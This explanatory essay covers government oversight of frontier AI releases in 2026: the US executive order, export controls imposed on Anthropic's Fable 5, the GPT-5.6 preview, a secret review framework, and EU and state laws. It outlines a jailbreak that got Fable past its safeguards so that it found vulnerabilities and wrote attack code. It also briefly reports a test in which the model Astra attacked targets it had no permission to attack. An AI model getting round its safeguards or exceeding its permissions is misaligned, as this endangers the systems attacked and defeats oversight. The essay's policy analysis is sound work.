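Developers of open models could also give defenders more time to fix flaws. Z.ai says that it and its partners found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reported that Z.ai had made only 53 of them public when it launched GLM-5.3. Eleven days later, anyone could download the model and start looking for the rest. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers until the affected projects had fixed, say, 90% of the serious flaws. Customers could have used the model in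 the meantime, and Z.ai could have cut off anyone who used it for an attack.

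## What governments can demand before a release

Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3, and developers have made most of the other release decisions described so far. The US government began to take a direct part in these decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

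### The order of 2 June 2026

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The agencies also had to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

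In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models for defence.

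The 30 days in the order come before release to "other trusted partners", and public release comes later, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 60, the public would wait three months. The order also sets no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could take part by offering a single day.

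The benchmark applies only to cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. This omission is strange because the case for withholding a model is stronger in biology, where defenders gain less from a head start. Other government testing may fill some of the gap, since Anthropic and federal agencies had already worked together on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

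The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Skadden's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), calls the American approach comparatively light-touch, partly because of this clause. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without relying on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

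The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what officials can do under that section, so they keep whatever powers other laws give them. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict a model that was already on sale.

### Fable 5 and the letter of 12 June

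Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after it learned of Amazon's report.

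On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, who were still allowed to use them.

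Nationality was an odd basis for a restriction prompted by a jailbreak, since the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American criminal. The restriction makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign intelligence services, a threat it cited as one of its legal grounds.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

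The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor basis for the letter, because the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

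It is also doubtful that a person who uses a hosted model receives an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill suggests that the department doesn't yet have that power.

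The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to how export rules treat software. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code, the version programmers write, can count as an export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not. This is so even though an engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source. If that possibility doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

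Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was less critical of the government and found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The objection about remote access still seems stronger, because the department would have to abandon a position that companies had relied on for more than a decade. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the question much less likely.

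Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the law, but Trump had just assigned the NSA's director to judge which models have dangerous cyber abilities, and the department restricted one without a formal NSA review.

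### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic disputed the government's reasons the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

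Anthropic later tested this claim on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk from what Amazon found was close to zero.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a lot of money at stake. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes the suspension harder to justify, though the department may not have known this on 12 June.

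The government could still have had a good reason to worry. A jailbreak that produces something harmless may lead to something worse, and three days after the launch, officials could not know how far this one went. Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only into Fable's safety margin, the low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Testers would have had to push the technique as far as it would go to check this. A pause of a few days for such testing would have been reasonable, but an indefinite worldwide ban on foreign users was much harder to defend, especially when companies and governments had no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

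Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would halt across the industry. This is probably true, since no developer claims that its safeguards are perfect. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What Anthropic agreed to

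On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable, the public version, which makes sense because the government could approve Mythos users one organisation at a time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

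By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the user's request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, even though, by Anthropic's own account, the gap it closed had exposed nothing new.

The company made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with testing
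- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and a look at its threat reports before publication
- staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
- work with the rest of the industry on a shared, voluntary security standard

A letter from Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic also agreed to collaborate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety.

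Early access to the safeguards is the most useful of these, because testers who see only the model can't tell whether the public version is safe to sell. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what happens if the company breaks a commitment. Anthropic was hardly free to refuse the commitments, because it made them after the government had shown that it could take the company's best product off the market in an evening.

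The government had also been in conflict with Anthropic before June, having tried earlier in the year to label the company a "supply chain risk", a move Lawfare considered legally dubious. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said this history made it hard to tell whether the directive was meant to address safety or to crush a company the government disliked. A published standard would have protected Anthropic from unfair treatment and, if the government's safety concern was genuine, shielded it from suspicion about its motives.

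### GPT-5.6: a request without an order

While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers first. OpenAI had already shown officials what the models could do. It gave access to about 20 government-approved partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July.

The government's reported reason was concern about cyberattacks, much like the concern about Fable. OpenAI complied but, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety, didn't think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The company described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

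The 13-day wait was short and much easier on customers than what happened to Fable's users, who lost a product they had begun to rely on. This is a good argument for reviewing models before release. But neither the government nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly what the wait was for, what finding would have extended it, or what finding ended it. The preview also covered the whole GPT-5.6 series, although OpenAI said only the largest of the three models, Sol, advanced the frontier. Holding back the other two is hard to justify if they added little to what people could already use.

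### The framework that only some companies have read

The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies.

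Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process had been "productive". OpenAI's customers have only his word for that, and they can't find out what the government tested or whether it asked for changes.

The secrecy may also keep companies that the White House has not briefed from volunteering, because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the preview largely left out open-source developers. They need a check before release more than anyone, because nobody can recall published weights.

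On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office had asked what standards the administration uses to restrict a model's development, release, export or continued use. It requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

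Some of the secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the benchmark's tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments would learn what the NSA finds difficult. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not to hide who should submit a model, how long the review lasts and how a developer can contest the result. The FDA similarly publishes what an applicant must show about a medicine while protecting trade secrets. The classified annex the senators suggested would allow the same for AI.

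The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. If American rules delayed the institute's access, the public could lose an independent test like the one in which Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack.

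The White House does not appear to have published the framework since then. It has instead promoted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to oversee those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing".

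CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and the companies set dates for some of this work on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a committee of independent board members meet to review compliance by the same date. External auditors could be valuable if they can publish the problems they find, but the companies will choose them and presumably pay them. The reported terms do not give officials the power to stop a release.

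### How voluntary is the American system?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later came to much the same conclusion, although the two think tanks usually disagree about regulation.

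Formally, a developer can refuse without penalty. Levi and colleagues note that refusing might hurt its chances of winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models. The Fable case added a larger risk, that the government would restrict the model after launch.

A simple calculation shows how much pressure this creates. Suppose that cooperating delays a launch by 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, and that refusing brings a probability p of a 19-day shutdown, as with Fable. If a day of shutdown costs k times as much as a day of delay, cooperating is cheaper when

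p × 19 × k > 13.

If a day of shutdown costs a company the same as a day of delay, the chance of a shutdown has to be above about 68% to make the company cooperate. But a shutdown breaks products that customers have already built, so a day of it probably costs much more than a day of delay. If it costs five times as much, an invented but plausible figure, a 14% chance of a shutdown is enough. The government therefore doesn't need to threaten anyone explicitly. It doesn't even need a strong legal case, because a lawsuit usually lasts far longer than a 19-day shutdown.

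Some evidence points the other way. Both interventions came before the framework existed, and officials may have been improvising. OpenAI submitted Astra for review and released it in early September, with no publicly known delay requested by the government. The pressure also works only on companies that the US government can reach. No American agency could have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 from China that August.

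The government can withdraw a model without giving reasons, so "voluntary" is still a poor description of the system. "Licensing" isn't quite right either, because American developers face the uncertainty of a licence without the published criteria, deadline and way to appeal that normally come with one. Transformer called it the worst version of licensing, and for Fable that seems fair.

### The EU's power to restrict or recall

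European law is stricter as written and more predictable, but the developer still makes the first decision. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | When | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and framework | The developer, after the government's review | Classified cyber tests | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Its own assessment, which it need not publish | At any time | For foreign nationals, if access counts as an export |
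| EU AI Act | The developer at launch, then the European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluation | Mostly after launch | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer that signed it | Its own risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators | Before the model enters the market | The developer must hold the model back if it finds the risk unacceptable |
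| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own published framework and risk assessment | At or before release | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Much the same as in California | From 1 January 2027 | No |

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market or society. It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

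The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it would accept from each of four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It may put the model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by launch.

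Of these rules, this one comes closest to a test that a model must pass before release. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own pass mark. The AI Office can challenge a careless choice, but the Code sets no limit on the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. Signing the Code is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

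Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand extra protections if its evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A case like Fable's would probably have gone more slowly in the EU. The Commission would have had to tie its demand to a duty in the Act or to evidence of risk. Anthropic could have offered changes first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, and could have challenged the decision in the EU's courts. This process would be a clear improvement if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says. If it was serious, attackers could have used it during weeks of dialogue, so a regulator also needs a way to suspend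 a model for a few days while gathering evidence.

A recall is much less effective for an open model because it can only stop the developer from distributing more copies. The decision before launch therefore matters most, and the law leaves that decision to the developer.

Levi and colleagues point out that European data protection authorities may also expect a developer to consult them first if a model poses a high risk to individuals. Italy's authority went further in March 2023, when it restricted ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and lack of age checks. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about four weeks. The restriction had nothing to do with dangerous abilities, but like Fable's, it took a popular chatbot away from people who had done nothing wrong.

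### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of its risks.

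No state official reads that report and decides whether the release can go ahead. The state can act afterwards if a developer doesn't publish what it should, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That last power lets a court enforce what was a voluntary promise. But a developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could reword a threshold, as Anthropic did in May, and stay within the law.

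California's penalties are also small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about California's fine.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. They must also send the office their summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This is useful because a law that applied only after public release would not cover an internal accident like OpenAI's in July.

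New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the final law follows California's approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

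The abandoned ban would have let New York's attorney general challenge a reckless release. But a court would have had to decide what risk is "unreasonable" when developers have not agreed on an acceptable failure rate. Disclosure is easier to enforce, but it leaves the public dependent on someone reading the reports and objecting.

Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. Companies rarely make a different model for each state, so the strictest duty in any of the three laws tends to apply nationally. This is one reason the Trump administration objects to state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's rules stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. If either happened before Congress passed a federal replacement,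 California could no longer require developers to explain a release to the public, and the public can't read the federal framework that would remain.
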